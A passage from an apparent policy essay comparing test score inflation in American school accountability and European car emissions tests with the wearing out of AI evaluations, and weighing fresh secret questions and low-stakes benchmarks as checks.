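In mathematics, about a quarter of the gain also appeared on the national assessment, so pupils probably did learn something. In reading, none of the gain appeared there, after only two years. Some of the remaining gain may reflect real learning that the national assessment missed, because the two exams didn't cover exactly the same material. Low motivation on an exam without stakes is a weaker explanation, because it would have lowered the national scores in the first year too.

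In 1996, Chicago began making pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored too low on a required test, and putting schools with too many low scores on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2005) found that by 2000 scores on that test were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends predicted. Among younger pupils, the policy brought no gain on a state exam without such stakes. An analysis of individual questions suggested that skills specific to the test and greater effort explained the rise. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, which didn't count toward these penalties.

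In the American cases, scores on the required test overstated pupils' progress within two to four years, even though pupils normally faced new questions each year or at least couldn't take the questions home. Teachers could prepare pupils for the usual format and topics without knowing the exact questions. Higher stakes don't always make scores less informative, since on the Brazilian university entrance exam they made scores better predictors of later success.

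### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers can respond to a test much faster than carmakers or schools. The CO2 gap grew mainly through redesigns, and the Passat's two redesigns came about four years apart. At that pace, a car model would have had about four chances to adapt between 2001 and 2016. A developer that fine-tunes its AI model every six weeks has four chances in less than six months. This is a strong reason to expect AI tests to wear out faster, but the comparison is crude because later rounds of adaptation may gain less than earlier ones.

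AI models can also memorise questions, which tends to make fixed-item tests wear out faster. A carmaker that knows the whole test cycle still has to build an engine that can follow it, but a language model needs only fine-tuning to do well, as in the CoEval experiment. China's standard doesn't stop a provider from training on its own question bank. Memorisation matters much less in red-teaming and uplift studies, so the car and school figures are a poor guide to how long those remain useful.

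The properties that AI tests measure also change faster. Excluding fully electric cars, the real emissions of new European cars fell by only 1% between 2018 and 2023, while official emissions fell by 16%, so almost all of the official improvement was false. AI models do become more capable within a year, so tuning may account for a smaller share of a rising score than it did in cars. But this rapid progress also hides tuning, because people expect scores to rise, and it makes old results go out of date sooner.

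A regulator with fresh questions can check a released AI model in an afternoon, whereas Kentucky had to wait two years for the next national reading assessment. Quick checks don't stop developers from tuning models to the test, but they can expose a false pass sooner. They help most with tests of refusals and factual knowledge. For help with building weapons, nothing records real-world results the way a fuel monitor does in a car, and a regulator can't wait for attacks to find out whether the test was right.

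An exam without stakes would be easier to copy for AI. A public institute could test leading models every year on secret questions, keep the results out of any approval decision, and compare the trend with results on the required test. The American national assessment can keep the stakes low partly because it doesn't report on individual schools. But there are perhaps a dozen AI companies, so even if the institute published only an average, readers could often guess whose model had lowered it, and companies might start preparing for that test too.
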